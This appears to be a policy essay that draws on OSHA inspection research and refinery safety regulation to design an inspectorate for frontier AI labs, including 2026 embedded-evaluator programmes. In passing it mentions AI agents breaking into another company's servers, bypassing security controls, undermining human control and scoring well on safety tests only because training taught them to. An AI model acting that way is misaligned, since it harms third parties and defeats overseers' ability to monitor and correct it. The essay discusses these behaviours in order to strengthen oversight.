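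Levine called the design a randomized controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evidence, but a U.S. Department of Labor review of the study disagreed and rated the evidence "moderate". The researchers never had the list from which Cal/OSHA drew firms to inspect, so they had to find comparison firms by matching. Some of those firms might have been drawn but not inspected, since inspectors had some discretion to skip a visit. The objection is correct but not very damaging, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, and the department's *Research Synthesis* (2014) gave no study of OSHA enforcement a higher rating.

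### The federal lottery

The same three researchers later studied an actual lottery, which federal OSHA had used to assign some inspections under its Site-Specific Targeting programme. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the work, covers 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Injuries that kept someone off work fell by 3 percent at the workplaces the lottery picked. OSHA inspected only about 80 percent of those, and the estimated reduction for a workplace it did inspect was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so Arnold Ventures called it only "highly suggestive".

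In their 2023 paper on targeting, however, Johnson and colleagues estimated that an inspection under the same programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. That is three times as many injuries as in the 4 percent estimate. The longer period explains little of the gap, since both sets of figures imply about five serious injuries per workplace per year without an inspection. A more likely reason is that OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the comparison group within the next three years. The 4 percent estimate did not adjust for this, and the researchers tried to correct for it in later work.

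An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 in those years, so the agency spent roughly $1,400 to $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented, depending on which estimate is right. These figures leave out employers' costs, but either is a low price for preventing a serious injury.

### A cutoff instead of a lottery

Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used a different feature of the same programme. OSHA put a workplace on its main inspection list if its injury rate exceeded a set number. The study compared workplaces just above and just below that number, which should be nearly identical except that OSHA inspected many more of the ones above it.

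In a 2017 draft, Li and Singleton estimated that crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a planned inspection by 22.7 percentage points. In the following calendar year, an inspection reduced cases involving days off work, restricted duties or a job transfer by about 20 percent, from a rate of around eight per 100 full-time workers. This effect is larger than either lottery estimate. But they found no clear effect on total injuries, on cases involving days off work alone, or on any of these three measures in later years. Their estimates were too imprecise to rule out effects they didn't detect.

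Li and Singleton suggest that inspections may have made some injuries milder, so that workers who would have needed lighter duties needed only medical treatment. The same pattern would appear if employers had begun to classify borderline cases differently. Li and Singleton couldn't fully rule this out because their data came from employers' own reports, whereas the California study used insurance claims. However, when OSHA inspected these workplaces again, it almost never cited them for faulty injury records.

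The least favorable result comes from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016). Contractors ran a randomized comparison and a cutoff analysis, and neither found a statistically significant effect on injuries or later violations, though all their estimates for the most dangerous workplaces pointed towards fewer injuries. The cutoff analysis used injury data from 2007 alone, and Li and Singleton also found nothing significant when they restricted their own data to that year. An effect of 5 or 10 percent is easy to miss in a small sample, so this evaluation is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

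### Whether a penalty followed

An older group of studies separated inspections that ended in a penalty from those that didn't. In *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, Gray and Scholz used records from 6,842 large manufacturing plants. Gray and Mendeloff (2005) applied the same statistical model to later years in *The declining effects of OSHA inspections on manufacturing injuries, 1979-1998*. In *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) studied single-site manufacturers in Pennsylvania and, like the California researchers, used workers' compensation data.

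| Study | Years | Fall in injuries after an inspection with a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* | 1979–85 | 22% over the next few years |
| Gray and Mendeloff | 1979–85 | 19% |
| Gray and Mendeloff | 1987–91 | 11% |
| Gray and Mendeloff | 1992–98 | 1%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Haviland and colleagues | 1998–2005 | 19–24% a year for two years |

Gray and Mendeloff could not fully explain why the effect faded in the 1990s. It is also unclear whether the effect came back, and if so why, because the Pennsylvania study used different data and different firms.

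Inspections without a penalty seemed to have no effect in either the Gray and Scholz study or the Pennsylvania one. None of these studies assigned penalties at random, so they can't separate the effect of paying a fine from the effect of having a serious hazard to fix. OSHA fines employers when it finds something wrong, and if an inspector finds nothing wrong, the employer has nothing to fix. Penalized workplaces may also have been having an unusually bad year, in which case their injuries might have fallen anyway.

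A rough calculation suggests that selection accounts for some of the difference. In Li and Singleton's data, about two-thirds of the extra inspections ended in a penalty. If those cut injuries by 19 to 24 percent and the rest did nothing, the average inspection would cut them by 13 to 17 percent, which is more than either randomized study found. (The workplaces were different, so this is only an indication.)

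The reviews of this research nonetheless favor penalties. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) screened 11,947 references and kept 43 studies. It found strong evidence in three of nine categories, including inspections with penalties, while the evidence on inspections without penalties leaned towards no effect. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues) was more critical of the research and called for randomized trials of enforcement methods.

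Safety improvements after an inspection extend beyond the hazards that the inspector cited. *Inside the Black Box* (Mendeloff and Gray, 2005) tested whether employers correct only the cited violations or whether an inspection makes managers pay more attention to safety in general. Citations for a particular hazard did reduce the related injuries, but inspections also reduced a wider range. *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2010) found the same in Pennsylvania, where citations over protective equipment prevented the most injuries. This is one of the more encouraging results for AI labs, because an inspector who understands only part of a lab's work might still improve the rest of it.

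In the Pennsylvania study, Haviland and colleagues found no effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees. Gray and Mendeloff also found larger effects in small plants than in large ones. These results are discouraging for applying the model to frontier labs, which have far more than 250 employees, and the California evidence comes from firms with only a few dozen.

### Why employers comply at all

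All these estimates concern workplaces that OSHA visited, and it visits very few. Gray and Scholz estimated a 22 percent fall in injuries at penalized plants, but calculated that all of OSHA's enforcement had reduced injuries in their sample by only about 2 percent.

*If OSHA Is So Bad, Why is Compliance So Good?* (Weil 1996) found that OSHA had a large effect on compliance with specific standards, despite the agency's low profile. This is puzzling if employers comply only when the expected fine exceeds the cost of complying. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (Scholz and Gray 1990) concluded from injury data that firms do not weigh penalties that way. For instance, employers responded to a recent penalty of their own, which should hardly matter to a manager who already knew the odds of being fined.

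More inspections don't always produce more compliance. In *Assessing OSHA Performance*, Weil studied construction firms that were very likely to be inspected every year between 1987 and 1993. Inspections only modestly improved their compliance with the standards. The standards inspectors cited most often also didn't match the main causes of death and injury on building sites. These firms are probably the closest thing in OSHA's records to a handful of labs under constant inspection, and their experience suggests that frequent visits can become routine and focus on the wrong things.

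Weil's puzzle may also arise partly because many safety measures pay for themselves. Injuries cost an employer money in insurance, lost time and replacement staff. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, linked OSHA's surprise inspections to census data on jobs and closures. Compared with similar plants that OSHA inspected but didn't fine, plants with fines below $100 per worker increased employment by about 5 percent and were half as likely to close. Plants with higher fines cut employment by about 1 percent and were 70 percent more likely to close. Watson interprets this to mean that low fines tend to go with cheap fixes that managers had overlooked, and high fines with expensive ones that they had reason to avoid.

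Watson matched plants on their characteristics, so unmeasured differences could explain some of the result, and the paper doesn't measure injuries. But it complicates the reassuring result from California, because an average effect of zero on jobs could reflect gains at some firms and losses at others.

An AI lab has less of this self-interest. When its agents break into another company's servers, that company bears most of the immediate harm, and the lab loses money only if someone sues or customers leave.

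### What one press release was worth

In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. About 1 percent of inspections reached that level. David Michaels, who ran the agency from 2009 to 2017, called the policy "regulation by shaming". *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the threshold to measure how publicity about one employer affected others.

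The reasoning resembles Li and Singleton's. An employer with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that the first is more likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA didn't announce the threshold, so employers had no reason to bargain their way below it. Johnson could then compare other workplaces in the same industry near an employer just above the threshold with those near an employer just below it.

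Regional offices didn't follow the rule consistently. In a 2017 draft, Johnson estimated that crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by 26 percentage points. After an employer crossed it, workplaces in the same industry and within five kilometers had 0.45 fewer violations at their later inspections. Because crossing the threshold led to a press release only about a quarter of the time, Johnson divided 0.45 by 0.26 to estimate the effect of an actual press release. The result was about 1.7 fewer violations, a 73 percent reduction from the comparison group's average of 2.36.

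Several checks support the result. The effect did not appear at made-up thresholds or at nearby workplaces in other industries. Before 2009, two regions already used the $40,000 rule, and during that period the effect appeared only in those two. The effect weakened with distance. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports reductions of about 36 percent within 10 kilometers and about 30 percent within 50 kilometers.

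Johnson's best-known figure is that one press release had the same effect as 210 inspections. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* explains the calculation. In the three years after a typical press release, OSHA made about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometers, and violations were down by about 30 percent. Earlier research had found that inspecting a workplace reduces its later violations by 48 percent. Matching the press release's total effect would therefore take roughly 311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48, or 194, inspections. The published 210 presumably reflects less rounded inputs.

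The figure depends heavily on the size of the area considered. It was 40 in the 2017 draft, which included only the 20 or so inspections within five kilometers. The figure also leaves out any effect an ordinary inspection has on neighboring workplaces. And OSHA can issue the press release only after it inspects a workplace and finds something that warrants a $40,000 penalty, so publicity can add to the effect of inspections but can't replace them.

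Johnson also found fewer injuries. Over three years, areas near an employer just above the threshold had 0.13 fewer inspections prompted by a death or multiple hospitalizations, a 47 percent reduction. That figure can't be quite right, because if crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points here too, a press release would have had to prevent well over 100 percent of serious accidents. The result is still decent evidence that serious accidents fell, though it is a poor guide to the size of the drop.

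Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many variables affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with improving it. The comparison at the threshold answers most of that objection, because the other variables should be the same on both sides. His stronger objection is that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 penalty never made the news. The first Trump administration discontinued the press release policy.

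Employers' fear of their own workers seems to explain much of the effect. *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that workplaces improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak. Johnson (2022) also reported larger effects in places with strong local newspapers. Violations of standards that the press release didn't mention fell at least as much as violations of those it did, so managers don't seem to have been using the press releases to predict what OSHA would look for next.

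### Too few labs to count failures

Researchers could not use any of these methods to show that enforcement prevents severe AI failures, because there are roughly five frontier labs and severe failures are rare. The federal lottery covered 13,251 workplaces with about five serious injuries each per year, and its main result still fell just short of statistical significance.

Suppose each lab averaged one severe failure every ten years, and inspections halved that rate. Across the five labs, failures would drop from one every two years to one every four. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 94 years of records from before inspections began and 94 from after. Even if each lab averaged one severe failure a year before inspections, the study would need more than nine years of records on each side, and no lab will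 be running the same kind of model after nine years.

Even a decade without a severe failure at the five labs would prove little, because the true rate across them could still be as high as about one every three years.

Choosing labs at random would not help much either. If a regulator picked two of the five this way for inspection, there would be only ten possible pairs. Even if inspections had no effect, the inspected labs would turn out to be the two safest one time in ten.

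### What an inspectorate could measure

A regulator could measure the effect of inspections at AI labs by counting events that happen often and comparing units smaller than a company. A lab may have hundreds of projects and training runs. Inspectors could examine a random selection of them closely and check all of them later, roughly as OSHA's lottery did with factories. Engineers on different projects talk to each other, so the comparison would probably understate the effect. That error is tolerable because the regulator would know its direction.

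One possible measure is how often an AI agent bypasses a security control. If this happens in one of every thousand sessions and enforcement halves the rate, researchers would need to examine about 47,000 sessions before the change and 47,000 after to detect the drop. That is too many for people to review, but software could do it.

Planted tests would need far fewer observations. Inspectors could have an agent attempt a forbidden action in a safe setting, without warning the monitoring staff, and record whether anyone noticed and how long it took to stop the agent. If enforcement raised the share of attempts the lab caught from 70 to 85 percent, about 120 tests before and 120 after would usually be enough to detect the improvement. Inspectors could also measure how long a lab takes to fix a known fault, or compare the risk summaries it sends the state with the logs behind them.

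A lab's own count of incidents would be the worst measure, because a company under pressure to keep better records will record more incidents. Levine and colleagues avoided OSHA's logs for this reason. OpenAI's notices to 100 outside organizations could reflect badly behaved models, a thorough search for bad behavior, or both, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Planted tests avoid this problem because the inspector already knows how many were planted.

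Nobody knows yet whether improving these measures would make a catastrophe less likely. The construction inspectors Weil studied could have reported steady progress on the standards they cited most while workers kept dying from other causes. After each serious incident, an inspectorate would need to check whether its measures had given any warning, and it should change them if they hadn't.

### Publicity for firms already in the news

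OSHA's press releases worked on employers that rarely appeared in the news. Frontier labs get far more coverage, and their competitors already hear about their failures, so one more announcement that a lab has been careless would probably change little. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, but it was facing a state investigation as well as bad press, so it's unclear how much of the response was due to embarrassment.

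Although the press covers frontier labs heavily, journalists mostly learn about a lab's internal use of AI from the lab itself, and the risk summaries that labs send to California are confidential. An inspector's finding that a lab had left a third of its agents unmonitored, for example, would be new even to people who read about the company every day. Such findings would also make it possible to compare labs, which general bad publicity does not.

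The labs' employees might then have the same role as the unions in Johnson's results. Few of them belong to a union, but they are scarce and can easily find work at a competitor. Watson found that plants with high fines had to pay new hires 4.4 percent more, apparently because their reputations had suffered. For a company whose main difficulty is recruiting researchers, this pressure could matter more than a fine. The comparison is imperfect because factory workers were worried about their own safety, while lab employees would mostly be acting on behalf of strangers.

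An inspectorate could test the effect of publicizing faults. Suppose it found 40 kinds of fault across the five labs. After the labs with those faults had fixed them, it could publish 20 kinds, chosen at random, and see whether the other labs fixed those sooner than the 20 it hadn't published. If labs reacted like the employers in Johnson's study and improved just as much on the unpublished faults, the test would miss some of the benefit.

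## Can inspectors judge a technically complex operation?

Refineries and large chemical plants resemble frontier labs more than the other workplaces OSHA covers do. There are few of them, the engineering is hard, and a plant may run for decades without a disaster and then have one that kills fifteen people. An ordinary inspector can notice a missing guardrail, but probably won't notice a pipe that has corroded from the inside. Governments have inspected these plants well when they sent specialists and gave them weeks to work, but for years at a time they did neither.

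### The company analyzes its own hazards

In 1990, Congress ordered OSHA to write a process safety management standard, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 in 1989. OSHA issued the standard in 1992. It applies to any process that involves more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid.

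OSHA could not write a rule for every valve in every plant, so the standard leaves most of the analysis to the operator. A team that includes engineers and at least one worker who knows the process must work out what could go wrong, what would prevent it, and what would happen if those safeguards failed. The operator must resolve the team's recommendations, document how it did so, and update the analysis at least every five years. It must review in writing any change to equipment, chemicals or procedures before making it, unless it is only replacing a part with an equivalent one. OSHA calls this review "management of change". The operator must also test its equipment, investigate near misses as well as accidents, and audit itself every three years.

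An inspector can cite the company for doing a poor analysis or for ignoring a good one. Only an experienced engineer is likely to notice a danger that an analysis missed, but almost anyone can see that the analysis recommended a new alarm six years ago and that nobody has installed it. The standard also requires equipment to follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", which mostly means codes written by industry bodies, so an inspector can compare a pipe's thickness with a published minimum.

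Under SB 53 a lab also analyzes its own hazards, but no inspector can ask for the records behind the summaries it sends the state. The act has nothing as strict as management of change. Such a requirement would help with the system Kwon and Casper imagined, which was assessed in January and had become much more capable by March. A lab changes its internal systems far more often than a refinery changes its pipes, so a rule would have to specify which changes count. Giving an agent new permissions or training it further probably should count, while fixing a typo in its instructions probably shouldn't.

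### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes a high-octane gasoline ingredient. They pumped liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling, and a high-level alarm never sounded. Liquid overflowed into a vent stack and erupted from its top, and the vapor exploded. Fifteen workers in and around nearby trailers died, and 180 people were injured.

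The danger at BP's Texas City refinery did not show in its injury figures. In 2004 its injury rate was about a third of the industry average, although three workers died there that year. Injury rates mostly measure falls, cuts and sprains, which have little to do with whether a tower is about to overflow. A panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, concluded in January 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its US refineries were managing their processes safely. OSHA could have made the same mistake, since Texas City would have been passed over under a programme that selected workplaces by their injury records.

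A lab could make the same mistake. It could reduce how often its chatbot gives users harmful answers, which is easy to count, while its control over the agents working inside the company got worse.

OSHA had inspected the refinery several times after deaths and accidents without recognizing the danger of a catastrophe. It had a procedure for in-depth process safety inspections, which could keep a team at one plant for weeks, but rarely used it. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, counted nine such inspections between 1995 and March 2005 in the industries OSHA had targeted, none of them at a refinery.

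In 1992 OSHA cited the Texas City refinery, then owned by Amoco, because a vent stack could release flammable material straight into the air instead of sending it to a flare. Amoco relied on industry guidance that permitted the design, and OSHA dropped the citation in a settlement. The refinery's 2005 explosion started at a similar stack. An inspectorate for AI labs would need experts who can identify a hazard and defend the finding against the company's experts.

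### A thousand hours per refinery

In June 2007 OSHA began a national programme to inspect the refineries under its jurisdiction, apart from those in its Voluntary Protection Programs. The team leaders had special training in chemical processing. The teams worked from a fixed list of questions and a second list that OSHA kept confidential and changed periodically, so that companies could not prepare their answers.

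A typical refinery inspection took about 1,000 hours of inspectors' time, some 40 times the OSHA average. Inspections between 2007 and 2011 found an average of 11.2 violations each, according to figures OSHA gave the Chemical Safety Board. The standard was then at least fifteen years old, and refinery managers across the country knew about the Texas City explosion. Evidently, neither the standard nor knowledge of the explosion had been enough to ensure compliance without inspections.

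But a thorough inspection can miss a fatal hazard. Washington State, which runs its own State plan, inspected Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes under the same programme and cited it for 17 serious violations in 2009. In April 2010 a heat exchanger there ruptured and killed seven workers because hot hydrogen had weakened its steel. The Chemical Safety Board later estimated that the failed part had been operating in conditions classed as safe on the industry's standard chart, so an inspector who checked the exchanger against the chart would have passed it. This is a serious problem for AI, which has no safety standard even as good as that chart.

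Inspectors would at least have enough time. The ten assigned to each lab in the earlier example would together have about 20,000 working hours a year, enough for twenty inspections as large as a refinery's.

### Richmond's fire and the refineries' fees

California did not join the federal refinery programme, saying that Cal/OSHA already had a specialist unit. That unit had seven inspectors for more than 1,600 sites. Between 2006 and August 2012, it made three planned inspections of Chevron's refinery in Richmond and issued no citations. The inspections averaged about 50 hours each, a twentieth of the time federal teams were spending per inspection.

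On August 6, 2012, a corroded pipe at the Chevron refinery ruptured. The vapor engulfed 19 workers and then caught fire. All the workers escaped, but about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment. For years, Chevron's own specialists had recommended inspecting or upgrading pipes at risk of this kind of corrosion. An inspector with no training in metallurgy might have found the problem by asking what the specialists had recommended and whether the company had done it.

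California responded by charging refineries for the cost of inspecting them, split according to how much crude oil each one processes. The money paid for more than ten new posts in the specialist unit. A 2014 law also requires refineries to send Cal/OSHA their schedule of major maintenance shutdowns for the following year, so inspectors can come when normally sealed equipment is open. Since news of a shutdown can move the price of gasoline, the law has provisions to protect trade secrets. A lab could similarly give inspectors advance notice of its large training runs, whose timing it would be just as reluctant to publish.

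In 2017 California also adopted a stricter process safety rule for refineries. It requires them to review how each process might corrode or otherwise damage its equipment, and to explain in writing when they reject a safer design. In a 2016 study for the state, the research institute RAND estimated that the rule would cost refineries about $58 million a year. Major refinery accidents had been costing Californians around $800 million a year, largely through higher gasoline prices. The rule would pay for itself if it prevented about 7 percent of those costs.

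Richmond is in Contra Costa County, whose own engineers have inspected refineries and chemical plants since the 1990s. The county's industrial safety ordinance took effect in January 1999, and Richmond later passed a similar one that the county administers. Around five engineers cover fewer than ten sites and audit each at least once every three years. Unlike the 1992 federal standard, the ordinance requires companies to look for the root causes of serious accidents and consider inherently safer designs. The county publishes its findings.

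The county reports that serious chemical accidents became less common under the ordinance, but the numbers are small, and the Chevron fire happened at a refinery that county engineers had audited. The city and the county both strengthened their ordinances afterwards. In November 2022 another refinery in the county, in Martinez, released more than 20 tons of catalyst dust over the town and failed to notify the county. The same refinery had a large fire in February 2025. Serious accidents therefore continued despite the county's engineers, a better-funded state unit and a stricter rule. There might have been more without these measures, but there are too few refineries to show it.

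### Investigators who cannot fine

The Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot issue citations or fines. Congress created it in 1990 on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and it began work in 1998. It can demand documents and testimony, and it publishes its findings and recommendations. OSHA must respond within 180 days to any recommendation addressed to it, but it can reject the recommendation. The law bars the use of the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies a little less reason to hide things from it.

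When OSHA investigates an accident, it asks whether the employer broke a rule. The Chemical Safety Board can ask whether the rule was any good and whether OSHA was enforcing it. Most of what the public knows about OSHA's failures at Texas City comes from the board's report. The board also recommended the Baker panel and asked the oil industry for better indicators of process safety. Under the resulting 2010 industry standard, companies count leaks as well as smaller events, such as a safety valve having to open, which are frequent enough to show a trend before anyone dies.

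The board has about $14 million a year and has often had too few staff to investigate every serious accident. The Trump administration proposed closing it in its budget for fiscal 2026. Congress funded it anyway, and it was still operating in early 2026.

AI has no investigation board with legal powers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and published a report, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. An investigation board for AI would be cheap. It would not need to prove a violation, so it could start work before anyone had agreed on the rules.

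### What a lab inspector would need

Refinery inspectors can rely on engineering codes that draw on a century of accidents, while AI inspectors would have very little to rely on. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the labs' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on a safety test may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on such tests. Cotra, who works with METR, wants outside investigators to focus on producing new evidence and to publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then check their reasoning, and it would be easier to tell good evaluators from those that are merely friendly to the labs.

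Cotra is right that nobody can yet certify a model as safe in the way an engineer can certify a boiler. But many refinery failures were simpler, such as a broken alarm or a recommendation that managers ignored. An AI inspector could already check whether monitoring covers every agent, who can switch it off, and how the company responded to the last ten warnings from its safety staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. It adds that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

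Inspectors could also check who inside a lab has access to its most capable models. Stix and colleagues found that the rules for pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides repeatedly limit who inside an organization can access the dangerous material. In the United States, for example, people who work with the most dangerous pathogens must first pass an FBI background check. Refinery rules have fewer such limits because refinery equipment is hard to copy or steal. Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access to a lab's most capable internal models, a written description of each system before the company starts using it, and two internal bodies to oversee that use. These recommendations are meant for companies, but an inspector could check all of them without settling any hard scientific question.

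The inspectorate would need some people who have trained large models and others who have secured large computer systems. It would also need ordinary investigators, who may know little about AI but are good at spotting contradictions between documents. Inspectors have to run an internal model to test it, probably on the lab's own machines, since no lab will let the weights leave the building. The law should therefore entitle them to a certain amount of computing time. Otherwise the lab could decide how thoroughly they test the model. Inspectors would also want their own AI tools for reading logs, because a lab's model might miss the same things the lab did.

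Pay is a harder problem, because the normal federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 and frontier labs offer experienced researchers several times that. An inspectorate would need an exemption from the scale, and even then it would mostly attract people who cared about the work. Fees like California's could cover the cost. If 50 inspectors cost $52 million a year, as estimated earlier, five labs would pay about $10 million each. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the largest labs.

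### Outsiders already at work in the labs

Two labs have begun to let outsiders in voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Evaluators with this kind of access are known as embedded evaluators or embedded assessors.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had started work. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members have company computers and desks and can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR publishes its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them, though it can require redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the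 consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on November 16. Each has a particular subject and gets the access OpenAI thinks that subject requires, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, at Anthropic | The company's analysis of its own risks | Anthropic can redact non-public information but has no veto |
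| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control in training, tests or internal use | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions; restrictions on using what staff say |
| METR, at OpenAI | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Covers only that run at first |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
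| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has been unusually open about its terms for assessing OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and had to approve the staff Transluce sent. Those staff can read models' raw reasoning and examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

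The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of these terms for anyone interested in internal deployment. If Transluce found a problem with a model that OpenAI's staff and agents use every day, it could not tell the public. The board committee would hear of the problem, which is better than nothing, but the committee oversees the company and has no duty to tell a regulator.

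Apollo has broader publication rights. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

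Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that evaluators learn what they have missed from employees, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to talk to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OSHA inspectors, by comparison, can choose which workers to interview in private without asking the employer.

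The arrangement was in dispute within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Whoever is right about the agreement, Apollo cannot get a warrant, as an OSHA inspector can when an employer turns them away.

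Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, because OpenAI set it up voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but should also recognize that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### What METR found, and what it could not print

The Anthropic arrangement has already produced something like a process safety inspection, in which an outsider checks the operator's own hazard analysis. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from using AI to automate AI research. METR read a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it questioned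 an important part of the analysis, because it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set for itself as an early warning.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report published the same day, omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted this material, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk and to list what it had to leave out, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

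Readers had less to take on trust earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* notes that, apart from stated exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Deeper access may bring evaluators closer to what a company most wants to protect. If so, evaluators with more access will be able to publish a smaller share of what they learn.

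A government inspector could act on evidence without making it public. The OSH Act requires OSHA to keep trade secrets confidential, and a federal employee who leaks one can go to prison. A regulator could read the redacted pages, order the company to fix a problem, and publish only the order. Cotra's objection would still apply, since outside scientists could not check the regulator's judgment, but at least someone with legal power would have seen the evidence.

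### Leaks and capture

The labs' worry about leaks is reasonable. Copying a refinery would take competitors years and a great deal of steel, but a useful discovery about how to train a model might fit in one sentence that an inspector could remember. Inspectors would also be a target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed in a security update that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026, and that others probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes neither group got anything sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. It makes sense to keep the most sensitive material on the lab's own machines, as long as this doesn't let the lab see everything the inspectors look at. Barring inspectors from working for a competitor for a year or two after they leave would also help, although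 it would make recruiting harder.

Capture, where inspectors come to share the interests of the company they inspect, may be the greater danger. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works out of a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

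METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that it has kept its independence. But the objection about withdrawal is correct, because an evaluator that a company can send away has a reason to be polite, even if the evaluator never acts on that reason. More staff or stricter rules on friendships would not remove it.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, and they still sometimes fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to get the problems they did find fixed quickly. More specialists might have helped with the first failure but would not have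 solved the second, and an AI inspectorate could also struggle to get the problems it finds fixed.

Money also ties the evaluator to the lab. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, and acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding it. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year. That is nearly four times the estimated cost of the whole 50-person inspectorate, so the industry can clearly afford inspectors. But a lab that chooses its own evaluator and pays it directly can replace it the next year, whereas under California's refinery fees, the company pays the state and the state decides whom to send.

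## Who tells the inspector that something is wrong?

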